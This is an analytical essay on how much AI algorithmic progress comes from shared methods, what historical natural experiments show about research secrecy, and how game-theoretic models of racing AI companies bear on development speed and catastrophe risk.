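"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examines which methods account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. The tested changes included the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Together, they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual savings, because some improvements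 overlap. Even with generous allowances for methods the researchers could not test, the total was below 100.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They project that the advantage of early Transformers grew to 352-fold at 2023 levels of compute. The 2022 Chinchilla finding, that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion, added a further 3.7-fold gain by then. These two changes make up 88% of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale. Those gains total about 3,400-fold for a large model of 2023, but perhaps only 20-fold for a very small one.

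The projection is long because the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations and the 2023 figure assumes more than 10^22. Mertens and colleagues looked for a similar pattern and found that compute had a somewhat larger effect in later periods, but the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because both changes came before nearly all the models in their study.

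*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of methods that help only developers with enough compute. Suppose a developer's capability is its compute multiplied by the quality of its methods, but any quality beyond the developer's compute level adds nothing. A leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 10, and both have methods of quality 10, so the leader's capability is 1,000 and the follower's is 100. If someone publishes methods of quality 100, the leader rises to 10,000 and the follower stays at 100. The leader's gain can't meaningfully be divided between compute and ideas, because it needed both.

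The same paper offers another explanation for the experimental results. Researchers may have developed methods for large models because their compute was growing, while those with little compute might look for different methods. Chinese work on efficiency could partly be an example of this.

### Why other estimates disagree

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how many times less compute is needed each year to reach the same capability. Recent estimates range from about 1.6 to 60, mostly because they measure different things. Even within the data of Mertens and colleagues, the reduction in compute is 7.5-fold for shared methods alone, 50-fold for the smallest model from a major developer to reach a low score, and 8,000-fold for the smallest model from any developer to reach that score.

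The low estimates come from controlled experiments. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by one of Gundlach's co-authors, compares methods while keeping the data and model size fixed, so it doesn't measure gains from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2026, combined public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. It found that better data was worth 12 times as much compute, and better recipes 3.7 times. But its models were small, and careful filtering may matter less for large ones, according to the post. Both experiments would miss most of the benefit of a method that helps only at large scale.

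Estimates based on released models tend to be higher because they include the effects of private methods, better data and sometimes distillation or tuning to benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, MIRI, a research institute focused on AI risk, tracked the model that had reached each capability level with the least compute. This measures how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a known capability falls, which matters to a follower but is weak evidence of how fast the frontier advances.

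*The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the cost of running models rather than the cost of training them. It started with the fall in open models' prices and subtracted the part due to cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined this result with three estimates for training.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Public recipes and data, small models | 1.57-fold |
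| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Methods only, with data and size fixed | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known pretraining methods, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Tadepalli | Running and training costs combined | 2.5-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared methods only | About 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given index score | 6-fold |
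| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Least compute used to reach a given level | 60-fold |

The figure for Mertens and colleagues spreads the 7.5-fold gain over the roughly 19 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods. Epoch's figure is a personal guess by the researcher Anson Ho, who thinks the true value is probably between 2 and 50. Ho acknowledges that one of his earlier estimates assumed every company's methods were equally good at any given time. He also acknowledges a critic's calculation that the assumption could have made that estimate up to nine times too high.

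The part of AI progress that comes from shared ideas matters most for exchange between countries, and only Mertens and colleagues try to isolate it. The experiment with public recipes and data comes closest to measuring what publication makes available, but it leaves out what companies learn from one another's products and staff.

### Methods that crossed between the countries

The most valuable method in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting is the Transformer, which researchers at the American company Google published in 2017. Developers in China and elsewhere adopted it. According to DeepSeek's published description, its V3 model is a Transformer that uses a mixture of experts, a design Google researchers had also applied to language models in 2017. Epoch AI remarks that V3's algorithms don't look very different from those of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released almost six years earlier.

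Methods have also moved from China to the United States. In 2021, Su Jianlin and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, published rotary position embeddings, which encode each token's position in a text. The American non-profit Allen Institute for AI uses them in its OLMo 2 model, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* lists them among the main changes between GPT-2 and OLMo 2. Meta also used them in Llama, an American model that many Chinese developers then built on.

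Some of these exchanges were more valuable than others. Rotary embeddings are one of the small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Most of these improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two each, and none came close to the savings from the Transformer.

It is harder to tell whether the leading American companies use DeepSeek's newer methods. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) lists DeepSeek's way of compressing the stored keys and values among the bigger recent changes in model design. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the designs of their best models private, so they could use this method without outsiders knowing. A list of documented adoptions therefore tends to understate what American companies take from China.

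### What the follower and the leader gain

The regression gives a rough estimate of how much a follower would lose without shared methods. A follower with one seventh of the leader's compute, which is also the ratio of Chinese to American cloud companies' investment in McGuire's figures, would be 0.67 behind in log-odds. Shared progress in the study added 0.69. A developer cut off from shared methods for a year and a half, and unable to find any of them itself, would therefore fall about as far behind as if it had lost six-sevenths of its chips, and about twice as far behind if it lost both.

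Shared methods mostly help the follower reach older capabilities cheaply, because the leader can use them too and gains more from those that work better at scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) considers a follower whose budget stays fixed and a leader whose budget grows exponentially, with both benefiting from the same improvements in methods and hardware. It proves that the gap between them eventually disappears on any measure with a maximum, such as a percentage score, but not on most measures without one, such as the length of task a model can complete.

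Even with a constant gap in compute, the size of the leader's advantage depends on how it is measured. The coefficient from Mertens and colleagues implies that a leader with 100 times as much compute as a follower is ahead by 1.58 in log-odds, so when the follower scores 50%, the leader scores 83%. Once shared methods have raised the follower to 95%, the leader is at 99%, and the gap has shrunk from 33 points to 4. But the follower still makes nearly five times as many mistakes as the leader. That difference may no longer matter to users with short, routine questions, but it probably will to anyone who wants a model to work alone for a week, with thousands of chances to make a mistake.

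Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead at the frontier without better access to compute. If they are right, controls on chips should do more than secrecy about methods to keep a follower from the frontier. But V3 came fairly close to the best models in their data with far less compute than they assumed, so their conclusion should be treated with caution.

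Ideas may matter more if shortages of chips, electricity or money slow the growth of compute. But Gundlach and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to slow too, because the most valuable methods need ever more compute to be useful, and researchers can't recognise them without large experiments. Epoch AI is less sure, because models have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute. It thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale do.

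## What happens to research when countries or companies stop sharing it?

Researchers who lose access to other people's work usually produce less of value. In the cases economists have studied most closely, the losses range from 6% to about a third for those directly affected. None of these cases was specifically about AI, so they indicate the direction of the effect better than its size.

Simply comparing open research with secret research would be misleading. During the Second World War, the US government kept thousands of patent applications secret, and later patents cited these inventions more than 1.5 times as often as others from the same field and year. As Gross (2022) points out in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, this was because officials had concentrated on the more important inventions, not because secrecy had made them more useful.

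Economists get around this by looking for natural experiments, events that changed access to some research for reasons unrelated to how promising it was. They compare what happened to that research with what happened to similar research that the event didn't affect.

### Engineered mice and Celera's genes

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled two kinds of genetically engineered mice that many biologists wanted. Onco mice are prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues. To use the mice, university scientists had to obtain costly licences and report to DuPont every year. Late in the decade the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most public medical research in the United States, reached agreements that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association.

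*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared follow-up research on these mice with follow-up research on other engineered mice, before and after the agreements. An early version of the study estimated the rise in citations at 20% to 40%. Much of the new work explored directions nobody had tried, and the published version adds that it drew in researchers who were new to the area. Scientists did not create fewer new mice, so there was no sign that easier access had weakened their reasons to invent. But the agreements covered academics, who mostly work for reputation, and a company that depends on income from its inventions might have reacted differently.

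*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) studied a similar restriction on human genes. Two groups were sequencing the human genome (reading out its full genetic code) at the same time. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put its results online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, published a draft in 2001 but charged large fees for its data and required companies to negotiate a licence for any product based on the data. Celera's rights to a gene lapsed once the public project had also sequenced it, and by 2003 the public project had sequenced all of Celera's genes.

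For up to two years, Celera controlled 1,682 of about 28,000 genes. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with, so Williams checked whether research on a gene picked up once Celera's rights had lapsed, and whether genes that Celera had controlled for longer did worse than those it had controlled briefly. Both tests suggested that the rights had held research back. Overall, she estimates that they reduced later research and products by 20% to 30%, and the loss was still visible six years after the last restriction had ended.

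This is probably the cleanest of the natural experiments, but it covers a small part of the genome. A quarter less work on 6% of genes is about 1.5% less work on genes overall, if all genes attract equal interest. The true loss may be smaller, since some scientists who avoided Celera's genes will have studied others instead. Celera may also have sped up the sequencing of the genome, since the public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003 after the company announced its plans in 1998. Williams notes that she takes Celera's entry as given in her estimates. If the company would never have started without the prospect of selling its data, the restriction may have done more good than harm.

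### Secret patents in the Second World War

From July 1940, the US patent office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret and put the application on hold. It issued about 11,200 orders, covering subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison. On 30 November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the orders at once. Secrecy could therefore last from a few months for an invention from 1945 to five years for one from 1940.

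Gross used this difference in duration to test how the citation gap between secret and ordinary patents from the same field and year changed with the year of filing. Among companies without government research contracts, a secret patent from 1945 was nearly 15% more likely to attract a later citation than one from 1940. He found no such effect among government contractors, whose secrecy was less complete because they could get permission to show their inventions to suppliers.

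Inventors who filed patents three or four years later were less likely to cite the inventions that had been secret for longest, but after that the difference faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up inventions, but that the original ideas were not permanently forgotten.

The secrecy orders did hide technology. New technical words from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in books until 1945, when their use jumped. But the government achieved this partly by keeping inventions off the market. About a tenth of the new chemical terms in ordinary patents appeared in Du Pont's product catalogues, whereas almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. Inventors also lost patent rights and sales, and some companies stopped patenting in the affected fields until at least 1960. The fall in follow-up work therefore cannot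 be attributed to lost knowledge alone. The data also do not capture any follow-up work before February 1947, because patents did not list citations until then.

### Science after 1914

The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries. Foreign journals arrived late or not at all, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted German and Austrian scientists. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930 to see how this affected their work.

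Scientists' citations of recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to their citations of research from home. They went on citing the enemy's prewar papers as before, so ignorance of the new work explains the drop better than spite does.

The effect on output can be estimated by comparing fields that had relied on enemy research to different degrees. Before the war, American biochemists had relied heavily on Germany, and 32% of their references to frontier research were to work from countries that later became the enemy. For American biologists the figure was 6%. After 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than would be expected from the biologists' record. For Italian physicists, who had been among the most dependent on enemy research, the estimated loss was 55%. These scientists had not caught up by 1930.

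Scientists' output fell most when they lost access to the very best work. The fall was about twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%. Output also fell by far more papers among productive scientists than among unproductive ones, though the productive scientists had been publishing more to begin with.

Because war disrupts science in many other ways, Iaria and colleagues allowed for differences between fields and camps in each year, left out chemists (who did the most weapons research) and checked obituaries to see whether scientists in the dependent fields had died more often. None of this changed the result much. However, scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seemed to publish less, though their decline was about half as large, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically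 significant for the top 1% of papers. Some of the loss may therefore reflect a general breakdown of international contact rather than the split between the camps.

### Chinese researchers after 2018

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned researchers who had not disclosed Chinese jobs or income. The National Institutes of Health had begun its own investigations three months earlier. By the time the department ended the campaign in early 2022, many American scientists had become wary of working with Chinese colleagues. In a 2021 survey of researchers at leading US universities, 16% of those who had recently done research involving China had unexpectedly ended or suspended a collaboration.

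*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) measured what this did to science in China. It compared two groups of Chinese researchers: 23,662 who had worked closely with Americans but never with Europeans, and 17,858 who had worked closely with Europeans but never with Americans. The two groups had followed similar paths before 2018. The table shows how far the first group then fell behind the second, as a share of its earlier average. The last two rows are calculated from the published citation counts.

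| Outcome for researchers with American ties | Change |
|---|---|
| Papers published | −1% (weak evidence) |
| Papers in the top 5% of journals | −9% |
| Citations | −6% |
| Citations, middle third of researchers | −6% |
| Citations, most-cited third of researchers | −13% |

The affected researchers found new co-authors as often as before, but the new ones had weaker records, so the researchers' output fell in quality but hardly in quantity. The losses were about four times as large as the Americans' share of the authorship on the lost papers, roughly what one would see if none of those papers could have been written without its American co-author. As in 1914, the strongest researchers suffered most, and so did those in fields that American scientists dominated.

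The effect on China as a whole is much less certain. Aghion and colleagues calculate that Chinese researchers published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021 and would have published 72,000 without the restrictions. They call the national effect modest because Chinese output kept rising. A loss of about a sixth doesn't look modest, but the calculation applies results from one group of researchers to all the others, and the same method gives a loss of only 4% in China's total number of papers. Li and Wang used a similar design and found a considerably smaller effect on the affected researchers. Flynn and colleagues found that Chinese scientists who cited American work were no less productive after 2018 than those who cited British work. The pandemic, which fell in the middle of the period, may also have affected the results, though it should have disrupted ties with Europe as well.

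Aghion and colleagues report that, in a study by Jia and colleagues, US life scientists who had worked with Chinese co-authors also became less productive after 2018, by about as much per person as the Chinese researchers did. About 146,000 Chinese researchers had American co-authors in 2018, and about 99,000 Americans had Chinese ones. If the loss per person was the same in every field, China's total loss was about one and a half times America's. A policy like this slows research in both countries, so it widens the gap between them by less than it would if only Chinese researchers became less productive.

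Joint US-Chinese research in critical technologies peaked in 2019 and has fallen since, according to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* by ASPI, an Australian think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department. The United States is still China's largest research partner. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* blames growing nationalism in both countries and reports that universities find it harder to maintain contacts without attracting suspicion. The institute argues for a less confrontational US foreign policy, but the fall in joint papers supports its description.

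### Do joint papers do better because they are joint?

People who want more collaboration on AI often point out that joint US-Chinese papers attract more citations. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) studied some five million AI papers and found that joint papers had more impact than matched papers from one country.

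Joint papers could get more citations than domestic ones because strong researchers are more likely to write joint papers, even if working together doesn't make the papers better. Suppose strong researchers get 20 citations per paper and others get 5, whoever they write with. If strong researchers write half of all joint papers but only a tenth of domestic ones, joint papers will average 12.5 citations, almost twice the domestic average of 6.5, even though collaboration has no effect.

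Matching can adjust only for differences recorded in the data, such as the authors' earlier citations. It can't adjust for how promising an idea was when it led researchers in different countries to work together. Joint papers also have an audience in both countries. Scientists in China cite Chinese papers unusually often and scientists in the United States cite them unusually rarely, so an American co-author may bring readers without improving the research.

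The China Initiative study is better evidence that collaboration helps, because it follows the same researchers before and after their American ties became harder to keep. Its results suggest that part of the advantage of joint work comes from the collaboration itself. However, the study covers the natural sciences, medicine and engineering as well as computer science, and the effects were clearest in fields such as materials science and chemistry.

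### Researchers who move

Papers leave out much of what a researcher knows, such as which experiments failed. People take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, and most of the Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 have stayed. According to Qian, researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. She estimates that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of American salaries, and thinks their shortage of chips also deters researchers by giving them less freedom to try new ideas.

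But the count of those who stayed covers only people who had arrived by 2019, so it leaves out anyone who never came. Flynn and colleagues found that the China Initiative reduced the number of Chinese students who enrolled in American doctoral programmes. If fewer come, the share who stay could remain high while the total shrinks. The averages may also understate how much a few returns matter. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, now Tencent's chief AI scientist, both came back from the United States.

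### What AI companies still publish

AI companies used to publish far more about how they built their best models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and training data. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave none of these and cited competition and safety as reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former staff, reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months.

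The nearest thing to a measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, computing power and products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers added new questions and scored some companies for the first time. The index also measures openness about products, which is not quite the same as openness about research. Counting papers would hardly be better, since a company can publish dozens on safety or biology without revealing how it trains its models.

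Chinese companies have cut back less on sharing research than American companies have, so American developers can learn more from Chinese papers than Chinese developers can from American ones. Something similar happened in academic science after 2018, when Chinese authors cited American work less but American authors cited Chinese work as much as before.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

In a 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected more openness in AI to bring mostly benefits in the short run. An idea costs almost nothing to copy, so publishing it lets more people use it sooner, including some who would have been shut out by monopoly prices.

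The effect on the speed of research is harder to predict. A company that gives away its discoveries earns less from them, which weakens its reason to pay for research. But companies were publishing voluntarily in 2017, and Bostrom saw reasons for them to do so, such as attracting researchers who want their work to be known. Celera's restrictions, for example, held back later research, but the company's hope of profit may have sped up the sequencing of the genome.

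Bostrom was more worried about the long run. If developers share their code and science, the leaders will be closer together when someone is about to build very advanced AI. A developer that pauses for safety work could then be overtaken. He thought openness about safety methods and a developer's goals carried less of this risk.

He assumes that sharing methods narrows the gap between rivals, but it may not when one rival has many more chips than the others. Open weights differ from shared methods because they also give rivals the results of computing that someone else paid for.

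### How far the findings apply to AI

The historical results that fit AI best are those about frontier research. In both 1914 and 2018, the most capable researchers suffered most from losing access to the best work. Their closest equivalent in AI is a developer with enough chips and staff to use a new method immediately. If OpenAI stops publishing a training method that needs 50,000 chips, a small laboratory may lose little, while Alibaba or Moonshot may lose a good deal. By contrast, mice and gene data were cheap to use once scientists had access to them, so nearly every biologist could benefit.

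Secrecy in AI is also far less complete than it was in wartime. The secrecy orders worked partly because companies could not sell their inventions to the public. OpenAI has to sell its models, and rivals can learn a good deal by querying them. A biochemist in Chicago in 1916 had no comparable way to learn what a laboratory in Berlin was doing. For this reason alone, a third is probably too high an estimate of what a Chinese developer would lose if American companies published nothing.

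A six-month delay in sharing AI research is about as long as China's whole lag behind the US, though it would hardly show up in studies that count citations over many years. By the time a rival gets a method six months late, the company that invented it may already use it as standard or have replaced it with a later one. But AI experiments can produce results in weeks, so rivals may rediscover a withheld method before its inventor publishes it.

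By a rough calculation, less sharing could stretch 12 months of progress to between 13 and 14 for a developer that relies on other people's methods. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year, and figures from Mertens and colleagues suggest that shared methods added about 3.5-fold. If less sharing cut the second figure by a quarter on a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range that Williams found for genes, shared methods would add 2.6-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow about 11-fold a year instead of 15-fold. There is no strong reason to expect AI to respond as genetics did, and the true effect could easily be half or twice as large. But sharing would have to fall much further to slow AI as much as a serious chip shortage could.

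A leader with good private methods would slow down less than this, at least at first. American companies have so far been able to keep their own methods private and still read what DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish. If Chinese companies stopped publishing too, whether to protect their revenue or because Beijing told them to, secrecy would begin to slow American developers somewhat as well.

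## Does rivalry itself make AI development faster?

Competing developers have good reasons to move faster than they would if they could agree on a speed. But the leading American companies seem to feel most of this pressure from one another. There is little direct evidence that rivalry with China has made them build better models sooner, and some of the two governments' competitive measures slow AI development.

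### Why competitors speed up

In a hypothetical example, two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to speed up. A company that speeds up alone takes business worth 3 from its rival. Each company that speeds up also adds an expected loss of 4 from accidents, which the two share equally. The table shows the result for A.

| | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −5 |
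| A speeds up | +1 | −4 |

A is better off by 1 if it speeds up, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both speed up and each loses 4. If both had held back, neither would have lost anything.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early mathematical version of this argument for AI. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. More teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Less obviously, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other. One plausible reason is that a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that dropping a few safety checks would put it ahead. If it knew nothing about its rivals, it couldn't tell whether dropping the checks would make any difference.

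### 18 months or 69

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster companies would develop AI when competing. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. There are three companies, and each company's compute doubles every six months. Each company spends 5% of its compute on safety research, chooses how much to spend on research into more capable models, and uses the rest to serve customers.

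Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. The risk of catastrophe rises with capability and with the speed of progress, but falls as safety researchers learn more. A catastrophe caused by any one company ruins all three. Each company tries to maximise

chance of no catastrophe × discount for arriving later × (value of the business + prize × chance of winning it)

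Companies compete for commercial leadership, and arriving first improves their chances but doesn't guarantee success. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

A company that arrives a month sooner gains 0.25% of its expected payoff from getting its money earlier and another 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. It also makes a catastrophe more likely, but two-thirds of the resulting loss falls on the other two companies. It will therefore slow down by a month only if the added safety is worth at least

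3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) ≈ 8.3%

where the safety gain is what a month's delay would bring if all three slowed down together. Under a common rule, all three arrive at the same time, so speed wins nobody the prize and the full loss counts. A month's delay then has to bring a safety gain of only 0.25%.

| Case | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
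| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies under a common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Spending only 0.06% of compute on research still uses more than a company's entire original stock, because each company's compute has grown almost 2,900-fold after 69 months of doubling.

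The 18-month takeoff is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the three companies and the 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on research, and set the strength of the incentive to win so that they would choose to. The model therefore shows how much more slowly the same companies would go under a common rule if all these assumptions were right, but it can't show that competition leads to an 18-month takeoff.

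The 69-month figure also depends on the model's assumptions. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the companies spend 0.72% of compute on research under a common rule, which by Gan's formula gives a takeoff of about 48 months. If safety researchers learned nothing from the extra time, no company in the model would slow down, with or without a common rule. Competition speeds up the companies in the model only because each one partly ignores the benefit of waiting.

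Gan names several conditions under which the model no longer fits its own assumptions. No prize, however strong or weak, leads companies to settle on 50% research if

- the takeoff at full speed would last less than about 13 months,
- the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%,
- a 12-month safety pause would still leave that chance above about 49%, or
- more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful models at all, rather than from training stronger ones.

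The companies could still race. With a shorter takeoff and the original prize, they race even harder and spend 95% of their compute on research. If the chance of catastrophe is below 11.8%, they spend more than 50% on research even without a prize for speed. That case may be realistic, because the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10% in surveys Gan cites. However, those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which Gan reasonably expects to be more dangerous.

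It is also unclear how much of the extra danger comes from the prize and how much from companies ignoring one another's losses. Removing the prize while companies still ignore those losses closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it when they already take the losses into account closes only 39%. In the scenario with a 25% risk, the figures are 69% and 20%.

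### When rivals can watch each other

In Gan's model, companies choose a research share once and keep to it. Real companies can change course when they see what their rivals are doing, which sometimes lets them slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, *g*, a fraction of the companies' top speed. Danger begins only when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge.

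The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is (λ), how much a company's profits grow with its own progress (α), and how much they shrink with its rival's progress (β).

| Danger from racing | What self-interested companies do |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Race |
| λ between the two limits | Race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pace themselves |

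Competition does not have to make AI development faster, even between companies that care only about profit. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, between those limits, both companies would earn more by keeping pace with safety, and they can do this without a government or a contract to make them. But if one is sure the other will race, it does better to race as well.

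Each company also has to see what the other is building. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if a company's model becomes visible only when the company releases it, *L* months after building it. A company could then race in secret and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival could react. With a six-month delay and *g* at one half, the lead would be three months of full-speed progress. In the middle range of danger, companies can keep pacing themselves only if this delay is short enough.

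In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, information about rivals makes a disaster more likely. Each team makes one decision and can't react to the others, so it can use the information only to judge what it would gain by cutting corners. When companies can react, as in the model here, information makes restraint easier, because they can also use it to catch a rival that speeds up, and a rival that knows this is less likely to try. AI companies release new systems every few months and respond to one another, so I think repeated moves describe the industry better, though neither result is universal.

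This kind of secrecy already exists, as with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, each government would need a way to see what developers in the other country had built but not released.

A company that holds back alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies in Gan's model cut its research to 0.06% of compute, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction from a common rule. In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan does not expect the accord to slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

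### Two opposite effects of openness

In Gan's model, if every company publishes its findings immediately, all of them slow down to the pace of the common rule. Working faster doesn't improve a company's chance of winning the prize, because no company can get ahead. Each company's research also moves all the others forward, so it can no longer treat the added danger as mostly somebody else's problem.

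Gan's model leaves out the benefit researchers get from using one another's work, which is why its result seems to contradict the evidence that they get more done when they can. In the model, three companies that each put 10% of their compute into shared research advance exactly as fast as one company that puts in 10% alone. The model covers how openness changes companies' reasons to do research, while the studies of mice, genes and wartime science mostly measure how much researchers achieve with the resources they have.

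Gan's formula allows a rough comparison between the speedup from sharing and the slowdown from companies cutting research. Suppose sharing made research twice as fast at every level of capability. If the companies kept spending 50% of their compute on research, the takeoff would last about 11 months instead of 18. To get back to 18 months, they would have to cut research to 12.5% of their compute, because a quarter of the compute gives half the pace. In general, if sharing multiplies the pace by *m*, the companies must divide their research compute by *m*² to cancel the effect. Under full and immediate publication, Gan's companies would cut their research compute more than 800-fold, so the slowdown would far outweigh the speedup.

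In practice, companies publish only some of their research, and only after a delay. A company that waits six months to publish can still be six months ahead of its rivals, which by Gan's figures multiplies its odds of beating each one by about 1.6. Companies therefore keep most of their reason to hurry, while rivals still get useful methods. If the delay were only a few days, companies would gain much less by hurrying.

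Keeping research private weakens the slowdown further. American companies that use Chinese papers but don't publish their own methods become more productive and can still win the prize, so they have little reason to slow down.

Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals. If American companies published everything and Chinese companies published nothing, the Chinese companies could combine the American findings with their own and get ahead. The Chinese government might also spend more. A country that believes it is hopelessly behind may put its money elsewhere, but it has more reason to invest once published models have brought its companies close to the frontier.

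Publication slows progress only if it leads companies to move compute from research to serving customers. If a company keeps its research compute fixed, because it has promised investors a new model or has no other good use for the chips, publication can only speed up its research. Companies today share their work late and only in part, and most of what is shared comes from China, so this openness probably makes AI progress faster on balance.

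### Who chooses to be open

Competition also affects how much developers share in the first place. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model a race in which each developer cares about its position relative to its best rival. Publishing a model brings a developer improvements from outsiders, but rivals can learn from it too. It pays to publish if

own gain from outsiders > resulting rise in the best rival's position

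Suppose a leader scores 100 and a follower 80, and either would gain 3 points by publishing its model. If the follower publishes, the leader learns little and gains 1 point, so the gap shrinks by 2 points. If the leader publishes, the follower gains 10 points, so the gap shrinks by 7. The follower therefore publishes and the leader doesn't, which is roughly how Chinese and American developers behave.

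If the gains from publishing are never negative, every release adds to the developers' combined progress, so that progress is greatest when everyone publishes. A race can thus slow AI down by making the leaders secretive, even while it makes them work harder. But Mladenovic and colleagues assume these gains and do not measure them.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a paper on the economics of release, finds that a company is more likely to keep its model closed if it is far ahead of the open alternatives. Such a company may want to make the open-source community less efficient, which would slow its open-source rivals.

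Free models can also reduce how much a company gains from improving its closed model. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a forum post, assumes that customers pay only for the difference between a closed model and the best free one. Suppose a company's current model is worth 10 to a customer, its next one would be worth 12, and the best free model is worth 6. The next model would raise the price the company can charge from 4 to 6. If the free model improves to 11, the current model earns nothing and the next one earns 1, so the gain from building it falls from 2 to 1. This reasoning about profits is fair, but a company about to lose all its revenue may still hurry to build the next model.

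### Has rivalry with China changed the pace?

Without any Chinese developers, OpenAI would still have to compete with Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Gan's formula suggests that a Chinese rival adds little to this pressure. When three companies are level, each gains 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize for every month it saves. Adding a fourth company that is six months behind barely changes this figure, because the newcomer gives the others one more rival to beat but also lowers each one's chance of winning.

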